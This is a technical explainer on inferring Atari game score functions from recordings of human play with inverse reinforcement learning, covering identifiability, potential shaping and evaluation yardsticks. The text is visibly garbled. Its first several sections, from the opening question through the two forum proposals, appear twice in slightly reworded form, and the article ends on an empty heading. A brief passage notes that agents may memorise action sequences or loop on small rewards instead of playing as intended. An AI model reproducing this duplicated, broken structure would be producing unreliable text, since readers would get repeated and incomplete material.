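# Inferring the score function of Atari games from human play

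## The question and how an answer would be measured

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer a goal from behaviour. An IRL method takes a record of what somebody did and returns a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action. The numbers are such that the recorded behaviour looks like an attempt to get a high total. Researchers want these methods mainly for tasks whose goal nobody can write down. The results are therefore hard to check, because there is no correct answer to compare them with.

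Each game for the Atari 2600, a home console that went on sale in 1977, contains a score function, the rule that sets how many points each event adds. A researcher can record people playing, have a learning program infer a reward function from the recordings without seeing the score, and then compare the result with the game's rule. The question is whether inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) could recover the score function this way.

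### What an Atari game gives a program

Programs play these games through the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (*The Arcade Learning Environment*, 2012) built on an open-source emulator of the console. In real time the emulator produces 60 frames a second, each 160 pixels wide and 210 high, in up to 128 colours. The program chooses one of 18 actions, which combine nine joystick positions with a single button that is either up or down. ALE also extracts the accumulated score and detects the end of the game. It defines the reward separately for each game, typically as the change in score from one frame to the next.

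Most learning programs work on a reduced version of the picture. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learned several Atari games from the screen and the score. They converted each frame to greyscale, shrank it, and cropped it to an 84 by 84 square that roughly covers the playing area. They then stacked the last four squares, so the network receives 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. Stacking matters because a single frame does not show movement. Several frames together give an approximate velocity, as the tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

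Later work uses a slightly different setup. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), the program picks an action on every fourth frame and the emulator repeats it in between, so the four stacked pictures cover 16 frames, or about a quarter of a second. That paper also shrinks the whole screen to 84 by 84 instead of cropping it. This keeps the digits in the picture in games that print the score, which is harmless in ordinary training but matters when the task is to infer the score function.

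Mnih and colleagues also changed the reward during training. Because score scales vary widely from game to game, they replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and left zeros alone. This reward clipping lets one learning rate work for many games, but, as they acknowledged, the agent can no longer tell a large reward from a small one. Anyone who claims to have recovered "the reward" of an Atari game therefore has to specify whether they mean the original or the clipped reward. The clipped reward is easier to recover because it keeps only the sign of each reward.

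### The vocabulary, in one game

In *Space Invaders* the player moves a cannon along the bottom of the screen and shoots at rows of invaders that move sideways and gradually descend. Suppose an invader in the bottom row is worth 5 points and one in the top row is worth 30.

The state is whatever determines what can happen next, including where the cannon, invaders and missiles are and which way they are moving. The console holds this in its memory, but a program that receives only pictures uses the last four frames instead. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, for example "with an invader overhead, fire 70% of the time and move left 30%". The true reward function gives 5 or 30 at the step when a shot hits an invader and 0 at nearly every other step.

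Rewards arrive late. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) gives this very game as an example, since a laser beam may hit an invader only some steps after the agent fires. An agent therefore has to care about the return, the total reward from now to the end of the game. Most agents discount it, multiplying a reward by a factor γ for every step of delay:

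Return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a top-row hit ten steps away contributes 30 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 27.1, and a bottom-row hit three steps away contributes about 4.9, so the distant target is better. With γ = 0.7, the figures are about 0.8 and 1.7, so the near target is better. A player who keeps shooting at the bottom row might therefore be impatient or might be working from different point values, and we can't tell which from that habit alone.

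The Q-value of an action is the return to expect from taking it now and playing optimally afterwards. Q-values obey an identity called the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and E is an average over any randomness in the game. DQN trains a network until its outputs satisfy this identity for the rewards it has received, though it can only do so roughly. Nobody computes exact Q-values by searching through every input sequence, because Bellemare and colleagues calculate that eighteen actions at 60 frames a second allow about 10⁷⁵ sequences in a single second.

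Researchers grade the trained agent on its total score for a whole game, without discounting. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reports that agents generally do better on that measure when they train on the discounted return, which discourages them from putting off scoring.

### Working backwards from play

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and searches for a good policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) states the inverse problem (IRL) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes the setting as a decision problem without a reward function. The learner knows the possible states, the possible actions and the discount factor, and can run the game to see how actions affect it. It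 must infer the reward function from human data.

The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes one way to do this with neural networks. A network learns to give higher reward to the expert's play than to other play, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy to earn high reward. The policy's games are then added to the data as new examples of play that is not the expert's, and the network adjusts its rewards. These steps repeat until the policy reliably imitates the expert, but none of them compares the learned reward with the expert's actual goal.

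Behaviour cloning trains a model to predict the player's action from the screen, without using a reward. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts this with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which searches for the reward that best explains the actions and then runs reinforcement learning on it. The work calls IRL "often ill-posed" because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

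The longer route can avoid copying a player's mistakes. If a player freezes whenever a missile comes close, an accurate clone freezes too. But if an IRL method infers from the whole recording that hits are good and losing a cannon is bad, an agent trained on that reward has no reason to freeze. It can learn to dodge and become a better player than the person it learned from. The hard part is inferring that reward, because the recording also fits a player who likes freezing.

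### Two proposals to try it

The experiment had been proposed by April 2015, in the comments under Kaj_Sotala's LessWrong post *Concept Safety* (2015). Two commenters, jacob_cannell and paulfchristiano, were arguing about whether a learner with unlimited computing power and perfect data could extract a person's values from their behaviour. jacob_cannell suggested a smaller version that researchers could run immediately. They would take DeepMind's Atari agent, withhold the internal score, and apply inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to recordings of expert human play. For comparison, they would train the same network on the same recordings by supervised learning, which amounts to behaviour cloning.

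jacob_cannell also predicted the result. The clone would pick up the experts' errors and level off at human performance. The IRL agent should "eventually learn a good approximation of the score function" and so come close to an agent that had trained on the real score. A later comment called the score easy to learn, because it is "a simple immediate visual function". There was a proposed extension as well, in which the experts play under an extra constraint, such as scoring without killing any other character, to find out whether the agent picks up the constraint along with the points.

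The prediction contains two claims, one about what the agent would learn and one about how well it would play. In the thread, jacob_cannell mostly cared about how well it would play and measured success as improvement over supervised learning. He set aside how anyone would know whether the inferred function was the true one. paulfchristiano agreed that the experiment could probably produce an agent that beat a clone trained to imitate the human, but objected that existing methods would converge on the human's most likely moves as the data grew.

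A more exact design appeared in 2022, under a hiring notice from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose new evaluations team was building tests of advanced AI models. A pseudonymous commenter, P., in *All of P.'s Comments + Replies*, was surprised that no standard public benchmark for learning people's values from behaviour existed, and sketched the simplest acceptable one:

- The players have never played the game before. They are told to maximise a reward that a computer can calculate exactly, and they really try, but they are clearly bad at it.
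- The program receives everything the players saw and did, without the rewards.
- It may then play the game itself, still without rewards and preferably with no score on the screen.
- Its grade is the true reward it earns, under rules published in advance.

The novices are the main departure from 2015, and I think a sensible one in design terms, though it makes the inference harder.

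## The question and how an answer would be measured

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer a goal from behaviour. An IRL method takes a record of what somebody did and returns a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action. Under that function, the recorded behaviour looks like an attempt to get a high total. Researchers want these methods mainly for tasks whose goal nobody can write down, so the results are hard to check because there is no correct answer to compare them with.

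Games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, are an exception because each game's program contains a score function, the rule that sets how many points each event adds. A researcher can record people playing, hide the score from a learning program, have it infer a reward function from the recordings, and compare that with the score function. The question is whether IRL could recover the score function from such recordings.

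### What an Atari game gives a program

Programs play Atari games through the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) built on an open-source emulator of the console. In real time the emulator produces 60 frames a second, each 160 pixels wide and 210 high, in up to 128 colours. The program chooses one of 18 actions, which combine the joystick's nine positions with a single button that is either up or down. ALE also extracts the accumulated score and detects the end of the game. It defines the reward separately for each game, typically as the change in score from one frame to the next.

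Most learning programs work on a reduced version of the picture. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learned seven Atari games from the screen and the score, in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They converted each frame to greyscale, shrank it, cropped it to an 84 by 84 square that roughly covers the playing area, and stacked the last four squares. The network therefore receives 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. Stacking matters because a single frame does not show movement. Several frames together give an approximate velocity, as the tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

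Later work varies the setup slightly. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) has the program pick an action on every fourth frame and the emulator repeat it in between, so the four stacked pictures cover 16 frames, or about a quarter of a second. It also shrinks the whole screen to 84 by 84 pixels instead of cropping it. In games that display the score, the digits therefore stay in the picture, which is harmless in ordinary training but matters when the task is to infer the score.

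Mnih and colleagues also clipped rewards during training, because score scales vary widely between games. They replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and left zeros unchanged. This lets one learning rate work for many games, but they acknowledged that the agent can no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones. Anyone who claims to have recovered the reward of an Atari game therefore has to specify whether they mean the original or the clipped version. The clipped version is easier to recover because it keeps only the sign of each reward, not its size.

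### The vocabulary, in one game

In *Space Invaders* the player slides a cannon along the bottom of the screen and shoots at rows of invaders that move sideways and gradually descend. Suppose an invader in the bottom row is worth 5 points and one in the top row is worth 30.

The state is whatever determines what can happen next, which here means where the cannon, the invaders and the missiles are and which way they are moving. A program that receives only pictures uses the last four frames in place of the state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, for example "with an invader overhead, fire 70% of the time and move left 30% of the time". The true reward function gives 5 or 30 at the step when a shot hits an invader and 0 at nearly every other step.

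Rewards arrive late. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) gives this very game as an example, since a laser beam may hit an invader only some steps after the agent fires. An agent therefore has to take account of the return, the total reward from now to the end of the game. Most agents discount it, multiplying a reward by a factor γ for every step of delay:

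Return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a top-row hit that is ten steps away contributes 30 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 27.1, and a bottom-row hit three steps away contributes about 4.9, so the distant target is better. With γ = 0.7, the figures are about 0.8 and 1.7, which makes the near target better. A player who keeps shooting at the bottom row might therefore be impatient or might be working from different point values, and that habit alone is not enough to tell which.

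The Q-value of an action is the return to expect from taking it now and playing optimally afterwards. Q-values obey an identity called the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and E is an average over any randomness in the game. DQN training adjusts the network until its outputs roughly satisfy this identity. Exact Q-values can't be computed in practice, because eighteen actions at 60 frames a second allow about 10⁷⁵ input sequences in a single second, by the count of Bellemare and colleagues, which is too many to search.

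Researchers then grade the trained agent on its undiscounted score over a whole game. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) report in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that agents generally do better on this measure when trained on the discounted return, which discourages them from putting off scoring.

### Working backwards from play

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and searches for a good policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) defines inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes the setting as a decision problem in which only the reward function is missing. The learner has the possible states, the possible actions and the discount factor, and it can find out how the game responds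 to actions by running it. The learner must infer the reward function from human data.

The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes one way to do this with neural networks. A network learns to assign higher reward to the expert's play than to other play, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy to earn high reward. The network then refines its rewards using the new policy's games alongside the expert's. These steps repeat until the policy reliably imitates the expert, without any check that the learned reward matches the expert's actual goal.

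Behaviour cloning does not use a reward. It trains a model to predict the player's action from the screen, as one might train a model to label photographs. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts this with IRL, which looks for the reward that best explains the actions and then runs reinforcement learning on it. It also calls IRL "often ill-posed", because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

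Inferring a reward and then training an agent on it can avoid copying a player's mistakes. If a player freezes whenever a missile comes close, an accurate clone freezes too. But if an IRL method infers from the whole recording that hits are good and losing a cannon is bad, an agent trained on that reward can learn to dodge and become a better player than the person it learned from. The difficulty is that the recording also fits a player who likes freezing, so the method may not infer that reward.

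### Two proposals to try it

The proposal comes from the comments on *Concept Safety* (Kaj_Sotala, 2015), a post on the forum LessWrong. There, jacob_cannell and paulfchristiano were arguing about whether a learner with unlimited computing power and perfect data could extract people's values from their behaviour. jacob_cannell suggested a smaller version that researchers could run right away. They would take an agent like DeepMind's Atari player, withhold the internal score, and apply IRL to recordings of expert human play. For comparison, they would train the same model on the human play by supervised learning, which amounts to behaviour cloning.

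jacob_cannell also predicted the result. The clone would pick up the experts' errors and level off at human performance. The IRL agent should "eventually learn a good approximation of the score function" and so come close to an agent that had trained on the real score. A later comment called the score relatively easy to learn, because it is "a simple immediate visual function". There was an extension as well, in which the experts play under an extra constraint, such as scoring without killing any other character, as a first demonstration of learning ethical behaviour from people.

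The prediction makes two claims, one about what the agent would learn and one about how well it would play. In the thread, jacob_cannell mostly cared about how well it would play, and measured success as improvement over supervised learning. He set aside for the moment how to tell whether the inferred function was the true one. paulfchristiano agreed that the agent could probably outplay a clone of the human player, but objected that existing methods would converge on the human's most likely moves as the data grew.

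A more exact design appeared in 2022, under a hiring notice from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose new evaluations team was building tests of advanced AI models. A pseudonymous commenter, P., in *All of P.'s Comments + Replies*, was surprised to find no standard public benchmark for learning people's values from behaviour, and sketched the simplest acceptable one:

- The players have never played the game before. Their instructions are to maximise a reward that a computer can calculate exactly, and they really try, but they are clearly bad at it.
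- The program receives everything the players saw and did, without the rewards.
- It may then play the game itself, still without rewards and preferably with no score on the screen.
- Its grade is the true reward it earns, under precise rules that every entrant has beforehand.

The main change from 2015 is the use of novices. With expert recordings, a clone already scores well, so the test hardly separates methods that inferred the goal from methods that copied the moves. Beginners' recordings leave more room to outscore a clone, at least in some games. Bellemare and colleagues report the scores of a beginner who had never played an Atari game. In *Seaquest*, where the player has to collect swimmers and surface before the air runs out, the beginner averaged 156 points over five games. Holding one fixed action for the whole game scored 160, and their best learning program scored 665. In *H.E.R.O.*,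 though, the beginner averaged 6,087 against the best program's 6,459, so a good clone would have scored close to the best program.

Hiding the score display prevents a method from learning to reward any increase in the number on the screen. That reward would track the score perfectly without identifying which events earn points.

P. also wanted a harder, two-player version in which the program never receives the recordings. The program would play alongside an imitation of a human player, and its grade would be the reward that human was trying to earn.

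Lawrence Chan replied to P. that the field probably had tests but no single standard one. IRL papers on video games already worked this way, though with trained programs as the demonstrators, and Chan pointed to two collections of human play, Atari-HEAD and CrowdPlay, that seemed suitable. He guessed that recent work was lacking because few people found learning values from demonstrations interesting. Researchers had moved to comparisons between pairs of trajectories (recorded stretches of play) or to feedback in language, and most had left video games for language models. Beth Barnes, who ran the hiring team, thought the benchmark was a reasonable way to draw academics into the subject but was unlikely to prioritise it, because she did not expect an inability to learn human values to be a problem for advanced AI. Neither Chan nor Barnes reported that anyone had tried P.'s test and found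 that it failed.

### Three yardsticks

P. grades an answer in the usual way, by training an agent on the inferred reward function and counting the true score it earns. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method and find it in the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The agent's score should be compared with the scores of the recorded players, of a clone trained to copy their actions, and of an agent trained with the same learning algorithm on the real score. jacob_cannell predicts that the IRL agent will score higher than the players and their clone, and close to the agent trained on the real score.

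A low result on this true-score test is hard to interpret. As *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) points out, the inferred reward may be wrong, or reinforcement learning may have failed to find a good policy for a good reward. Training an agent on the real score is a partial control. If that agent also plays badly, the algorithm is a likely cause. But two reward functions with the same best policy can differ in how easily an algorithm learns from them, so the control can't always identify the cause.

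A high result does not show that the method recovered the score either. Gleave and colleagues give a small example with three reachable states. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, so its behaviour does not reveal that the rest of the ranking is wrong. *Space Invaders* is a more realistic example. The game ends if the invaders reach the bottom of the screen, so an agent rewarded only for staying alive still has good reason to shoot them, and it will collect points by doing so even though its reward function does not include points. A harmless saucer that crosses the top of the screen carrying a large bonus would be worth nothing to this agent.

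Machado and colleagues note that the original ALE is fully deterministic, so each game always starts in the same state and the same actions always lead to the same outcome. An agent can therefore reach a high score by memorising one good sequence of actions, without understanding the game. Their remedy, "sticky actions", makes the emulator sometimes repeat the previous action instead of the new one, which disrupts a memorised sequence. They also note that in some games an agent can maximise its score by collecting small rewards in a loop and ignoring what people would consider the point of the game. An agent with exactly the right reward function might then play unlike any human recording.

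Reward agreement avoids these problems by comparing the inferred reward directly with the true one, without evaluating play. This is possible in Atari because the true reward is available. The comparison should ignore differences that don't affect the best policy. Doubling every reward is one such difference, and potential shaping, which moves reward between moments of play, is another. For example, a reward given when a well-aimed shot leaves the cannon, instead of when it lands, can be a shaped version of the score. Gleave and colleagues constructed a distance between reward functions that ignores both kinds of difference. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) instead measures how similarly the two functions rank a large, varied set of trajectories.

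The answer depends on which situations are compared. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) restricts the comparison to transitions that are approximately possible in the environment, since a learned network may output anything for a screen that could never occur. Agreement can also be partial. An inferred reward might identify the events that score but get their relative values wrong, for example by giving the same reward for a 5-point invader as for a 30-point one. That would count as full recovery of the clipped reward but only partial recovery of the score function.

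The changed-game test asks whether the inferred reward still works when the game behaves differently. In the three-state example, if the way to A is blocked, the agent that had looked faultless heads for C, the user's least favourite. For Atari, the experimenter should change how things move or what is dangerous, keep the scoring the same, and train a new agent in the changed game on the reward inferred from the original. In a version of *Space Invaders* where the invaders neither fire nor descend, an agent with the survival reward can sit still forever, while one with the true score function keeps shooting. Machado and colleagues added alternative game modes and difficulty levels to ALE, and experimenters can use these instead of writing new games, provided they check that the scoring stays the same.

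This is the most demanding test, and more recordings may not be enough to pass it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, under the field's standard assumptions, demonstrations from one fixed environment leave part of the reward undetermined, but demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can remove the ambiguity.

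## Theory: what unlimited error-free recordings would determine

Suppose a researcher has endless recordings and knows exactly how the player turns goals into moves, how the game responds to each action, and how heavily the player discounts future rewards. Counting moves then gives the true probability of every action in every state. The recordings still don't determine the score function, because one number for each state could take any value and still fit them. Only an extra assumption or a different kind of recording can supply those numbers.

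### From moves to Q-values, and from Q-values to rewards

The usual model is the Boltzmann-rational player, who picks better actions more often:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

The sum runs over all actions a′ available in state s. The rationality constant β sets how reliably the player picks the best action. At β = 0 the player presses buttons at random, and as β grows the player comes to pick the best action almost every time. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) tests an algorithm that uses this model on two Atari games, among other tasks.

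Dividing the probability of one action by that of another and taking logarithms gives

log [P(a | s) / P(b | s)] = β[Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]

If a player with β = 0.1 shoots 73% of the time and waits 27% of the time, the left side is 1, so shooting is worth 10 points more than waiting. The two Q-values might be 10 and 0, or 1,010 and 1,000. Both pairs give the same choice probabilities, because adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state multiplies the top and bottom of the choice formula by the same factor, which cancels.

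The player's inconsistency makes it possible to measure how much better one action is than another. If a flawless player always shoots, we can infer that shooting is best, but not whether it is better by 1 point or by 1,000. A reward function that is zero everywhere also fits, since every action is then optimal. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* assumes a player who always takes the best action, finitely many states, and a reward that depends only on the state. Many reward functions fit such a player, so the paper adds a preference for the one that separates the player's policy most sharply from the alternatives.

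The second step goes from Q-values to rewards. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives the inverse Bellman equation:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[max Q(s′, a′)]

The expected reward for an action is its Q-value minus the expected discounted value of the next state. Q-values and expected rewards therefore correspond one-to-one, as Bajgar and colleagues note. Computing the rewards from the Q-values takes little computation, whereas computing the Q-values from the rewards takes a full run of reinforcement learning. Recordings would determine the expected rewards if they determined the Q-values, but they determine only the differences between the Q-values of actions in the same state.

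### Potential shaping

Take a reward function R that fits the recordings, and lower every Q-value in state s by some amount Φ(s), chosen separately for each state. No choice probability changes. The inverse Bellman equation then gives a new reward function:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping, and Φ is the potential. The player gains extra reward on entering a state with high potential and loses it on leaving. The potential has to be zero when the game ends, so that all the extra reward has been subtracted by then.

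A game with two decisions shows the effect. In state A, shooting scores 10 and waiting scores 0, and both lead to state B. In B, collecting a prize scores 30 and skipping it scores 0, and the game ends. There is no discounting. Now put a potential of 20 on B and 0 on A:

| | Shoot in A | Wait in A | Collect in B | Skip in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score function | 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| With a potential of 20 on B | 30 | 20 | 10 | −20 |

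Shooting still beats waiting by 10, and collecting still beats skipping by 30, so with β = 0.1 a player pursuing either reward function shoots 73% of the time and collects 95% of the time. Whole games also have the same totals under both functions: 40 for shooting and collecting, 30 for waiting and collecting, 10 for shooting and skipping, and 0 for neither. No quantity of recordings could therefore show which function is right, even though under the second, waiting appears to score 20 and the prize appears to be worth a third of its true value.

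Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied this as a way to help agents learn by rewarding progress before the real reward arrives. They proved that adding a potential-based reward leaves the best policies unchanged, as does multiplying all rewards by a positive number. They also proved that, without further knowledge of the game, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policies.

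The same thing can happen in *Space Invaders*, where we supposed earlier that a bottom-row invader scores 5 and a top-row one 30. If the potential is 20 times the number of invaders destroyed so far in the wave, the inferred reward becomes 25 for a bottom-row hit and 50 for a top-row hit, so the apparent ratio between the two rows falls from 6 to 2. The inferred reward also includes a large deduction when the wave or the game ends. A person would find that deduction absurd, but with it included, the player's choices are exactly the same as under the original scores.

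Chance adds a second freedom in choosing the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) lets the reward depend on the state that follows an action as well as on the action. Q-values depend only on the average of this reward over possible outcomes. If a shot hits half the time, a reward of 30 for a hit and 0 for a miss gives the same Q-values as a reward of 15 for every shot. In the original ALE, which is deterministic, this matters only for transitions that can never happen, but with sticky actions it applies to ordinary play.

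If β is unknown, the recordings don't determine the scale of the rewards either. In the two-decision game, they give log ratios of 1 in A and 3 in B. These correspond to differences of 10 and 30 points if β = 0.1, and 100 and 300 if β = 0.01, so only the ratio of 1 to 3 is determined. The unknown scale matters less than the free potential. One event with a known value would restore the scale, and the clipped reward doesn't depend on it because clipping keeps only signs. The clipped reward does depend on the potential. In the table above, a shift of 20 turned one 0 into a positive reward and another into a negative one.

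### Requiring zero reward for doing nothing

The simplest remedy is to assume that inaction earns nothing. In the two-decision game, skipping then has a reward of 0 and, because the game ends there, a Q-value of 0. Collecting is better by 30, so its Q-value is 30, and so is the value of B. Waiting in A earns 0 and leads to B, so its Q-value is 30. Shooting is better by 10, so its Q-value is 40, and subtracting the value of B leaves a reward of 10. This recovers the score function if β is known, and recovers it up to scale otherwise.

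*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves a general version of this. Its player model differs slightly from the Boltzmann-rational one in that the player allows for their own future randomness when valuing the next state. This changes none of the choice probabilities in the two-decision game, because both actions in A lead to the same state. The extra assumption can fix the reward of one "anchor" action in each state, or any weighted average of the rewards there. If the player takes every action with positive probability, and the discount factor and β are known, exactly one reward function fits both the recordings and the assumption.

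A unique answer can still be wrong. Suppose the researcher requires the rewards in each state to average zero, another standard choice. The two-decision game then has the unique solution 5 for shooting, −5 for waiting, 15 for collecting and −15 for skipping. This solution fits the recordings perfectly but is wrong. The researcher can't use the recordings to test the assumption, because every potential fits them equally well.

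The anchor method assumes that doing nothing earns no points, which is not always true in Atari. One of the 18 actions seems to suit the method because it leaves the joystick centred and the button up, but a player can fire, let go of the controls, and receive 30 points when the shot lands. The method moves that credit back to the moment of firing. With γ = 0.99 and a hit ten steps later, it infers a reward of about 27.1 for the well-aimed shot and 0 for the hit. In general, the method credits each action with the extra points that action would bring if the player did nothing from then on. The result is a shaped version of the score that has the same best policies but misidentifies which events earn points.

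Because score events are sparse, one could instead look for the reward function with the fewest non-zero entries. This works in the two-decision game, where any non-zero potential on B makes at least three of the four rewards non-zero. It doesn't determine whether a shot is rewarded when it is fired or when it lands, because a single reward is equally sparse at either time.

### A second player or a second game

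Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe exactly what one player in one game leaves open, for the player who allows for their own randomness. Choose any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward function then makes the recorded policy optimal and gives each state the value v(s):

R(s, a) = (1/β) log P(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With 18 actions, each state has 18 unknown rewards, but the 18 action probabilities add up to 1, so they supply only 17 independent facts. This leaves one number per state undetermined, because a Q-value adds the points an action earns now to the value of where it leads, and the recordings show only the sum.

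A second set of recordings can separate the two parts. Cao and colleagues consider two players who pursue the same reward with different discount factors or under different dynamics. If the two situations differ enough, in a sense Cao and colleagues define, the two policies together determine the reward up to one constant. They tested this on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions. From one policy with a discount factor of 0.95, their program found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not match the true ones. When they added the best policy for a discount factor of 0.25, it found the true rewards up to a constant from all six random starting points, with some numerical error.

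Observing play under a second discount factor adds no information in the two-decision game, because both actions in A lead to B, so a patient player and an impatient one shoot equally often. The method requires choices between points now and points later, such as the choice between the near bottom-row invader and the distant top-row one. Atari games have many such choices, and people presumably differ in patience.

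A harder requirement is knowing each player's discount factor, which a recording doesn't include. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examines the case where the discount factors are unknown. In a small test problem with two experts, every pair of discount factors tested produced a unique reward function, up to a constant, that explained both experts. About 40% of these functions generalised poorly to new tasks. A researcher who guessed the wrong discount factors would therefore get a single, well-fitting answer and no sign that the guess was wrong. In the paper's full experiments, only the true discount factors allowed any reward function to fit, so it may be possible to infer them from a more varied set of players.

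Changing the dynamics, for instance with ALE's alternative modes, avoids that problem if the change affects the relevant part of the game. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), two environments fail to identify the reward if one potential in the first and another in the second produce the same altered reward function. Suppose a new mode of *Space Invaders* changes only how the saucer moves. Any potential that depends only on the rows of invaders, which behave as before, would alter the reward identically in both modes, so recordings from the new mode would not reveal it. A mode that changes how shots travel would be more useful for distinguishing a reward for firing from a reward for hitting.

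The leftover constant also matters because Atari games end. Cao and colleagues analyse a process that never ends, where adding 1 to every reward doesn't affect behaviour. In an Atari game, earning an extra 1 per step until the game is over gives an agent a reason to stay alive and stop taking risks for points. The researcher has to treat "game over" as a state with its own reward and subtract the value the method assigns to it from every reward.

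### One player in one game, with a simpler reward

Theorists have also found conditions under which a single game is enough. They restrict the form of the reward.

One restriction is that the reward depends only on the state, not the action. This is close to jacob_cannell's guess that the score is a simple visual function of the screen. Cao and colleagues prove that in a deterministic game, such a reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when chains of links connect all the game's states. Two states are linked if the player can choose between them from the same previous state.

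A shot in flight fails this test. Take all the situations in which a shot is at a given height in a given column, regardless of where the cannon has moved since firing. One step later the shot is slightly higher, and no other situation leads there. The player can choose where the cannon goes but not whether the shot advances, so no link joins the earlier group to the later one. Moving the reward from the hit to any earlier point on the shot's path, as far back as the moment the shot leaves the cannon, therefore doesn't affect any choice. The same is true of an animation that plays after a lost life while the joystick has no effect.

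The other restriction concerns time. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the game lasts a known number of moves and starts in one fixed state, that the reward for an action doesn't depend on when it is taken, and that the dynamics are deterministic. With the same player model as Cao and colleagues, the probability of a whole game is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Recordings therefore always determine the difference in total reward between any two possible games, which Kim and colleagues call weak identifiability. If the player doesn't discount and β is known, the recordings determine the final score of every possible game up to a shared constant.

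Determining the individual rewards, called strong identifiability, requires more. The player must be able to reach every combination of state and action in exactly the same number of moves from the start, and the game must last at least twice that long. If every state can be reached from every other, a single state in which the player can remain is enough to meet the first requirement. The time limit helps because the same state comes up with different numbers of moves left. Only immediate points affect the player's choice on the last move, while future points also matter when many moves are left, so comparing the choices separates present from future reward.

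The two-decision game meets the weak condition but fails the strong one. All four totals are correct, but nobody is ever in A on the second move, so there is nothing to compare. Many Atari games fail the strong condition in a similar way. If each new wave is faster than the last, the opening position never returns, and Cao and colleagues show that adding a constant to the rewards of a state nobody revisits has no effect on decisions. Atari games also usually end when the lives run out rather than after a fixed number of moves.

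Even the weak version can fail when outcomes are random. In a counterexample by Kim and colleagues, every action leads to every state with equal probability, and one state is worth 10 more than the rest. The best the player can do is choose at random, as if all states were worth the same. Recordings of play would also not reveal an Atari bonus that arrives at a fixed time whatever the player does.

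### States no player reaches

All of these results require the player's action probabilities in every state that matters. Cao and colleagues point out that recordings carry no information about states the player can't reach. If a game contains a secret room with no entrance, the recordings are consistent with any score for its contents. This is harmless for an agent playing the same game, since it can't get in either. It matters if the researcher adds a door to the room, or uses the reward model to score a screen that never occurs in the game.

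With unlimited data, a Boltzmann-rational player eventually visits every reachable state, because no action has a probability of zero. However, a player with β = 0.1 chooses a move worth 200 points less than the only alternative about once in 485 million visits to the state. Researchers would need recordings on that scale to measure how bad the move is, and far more for a state that takes several such moves to reach. More data reduces this problem, at least in principle, but has no effect on the free potential.

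Sparse scoring also makes it harder to recover rewards from estimated Q-values. The true reward is zero at most steps, so an action's Q-value should exactly equal the discounted value of the next state. If both are near 1,000 and the estimates are off by 1%, subtracting one from the other can produce a false reward of 10 or 20 points, which is more than a bottom-row invader is worth. Unlimited data would remove these errors too, but they suggest that real datasets will give much more accurate estimates of Q-value differences than of rewards.

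### When an equivalent reward is enough

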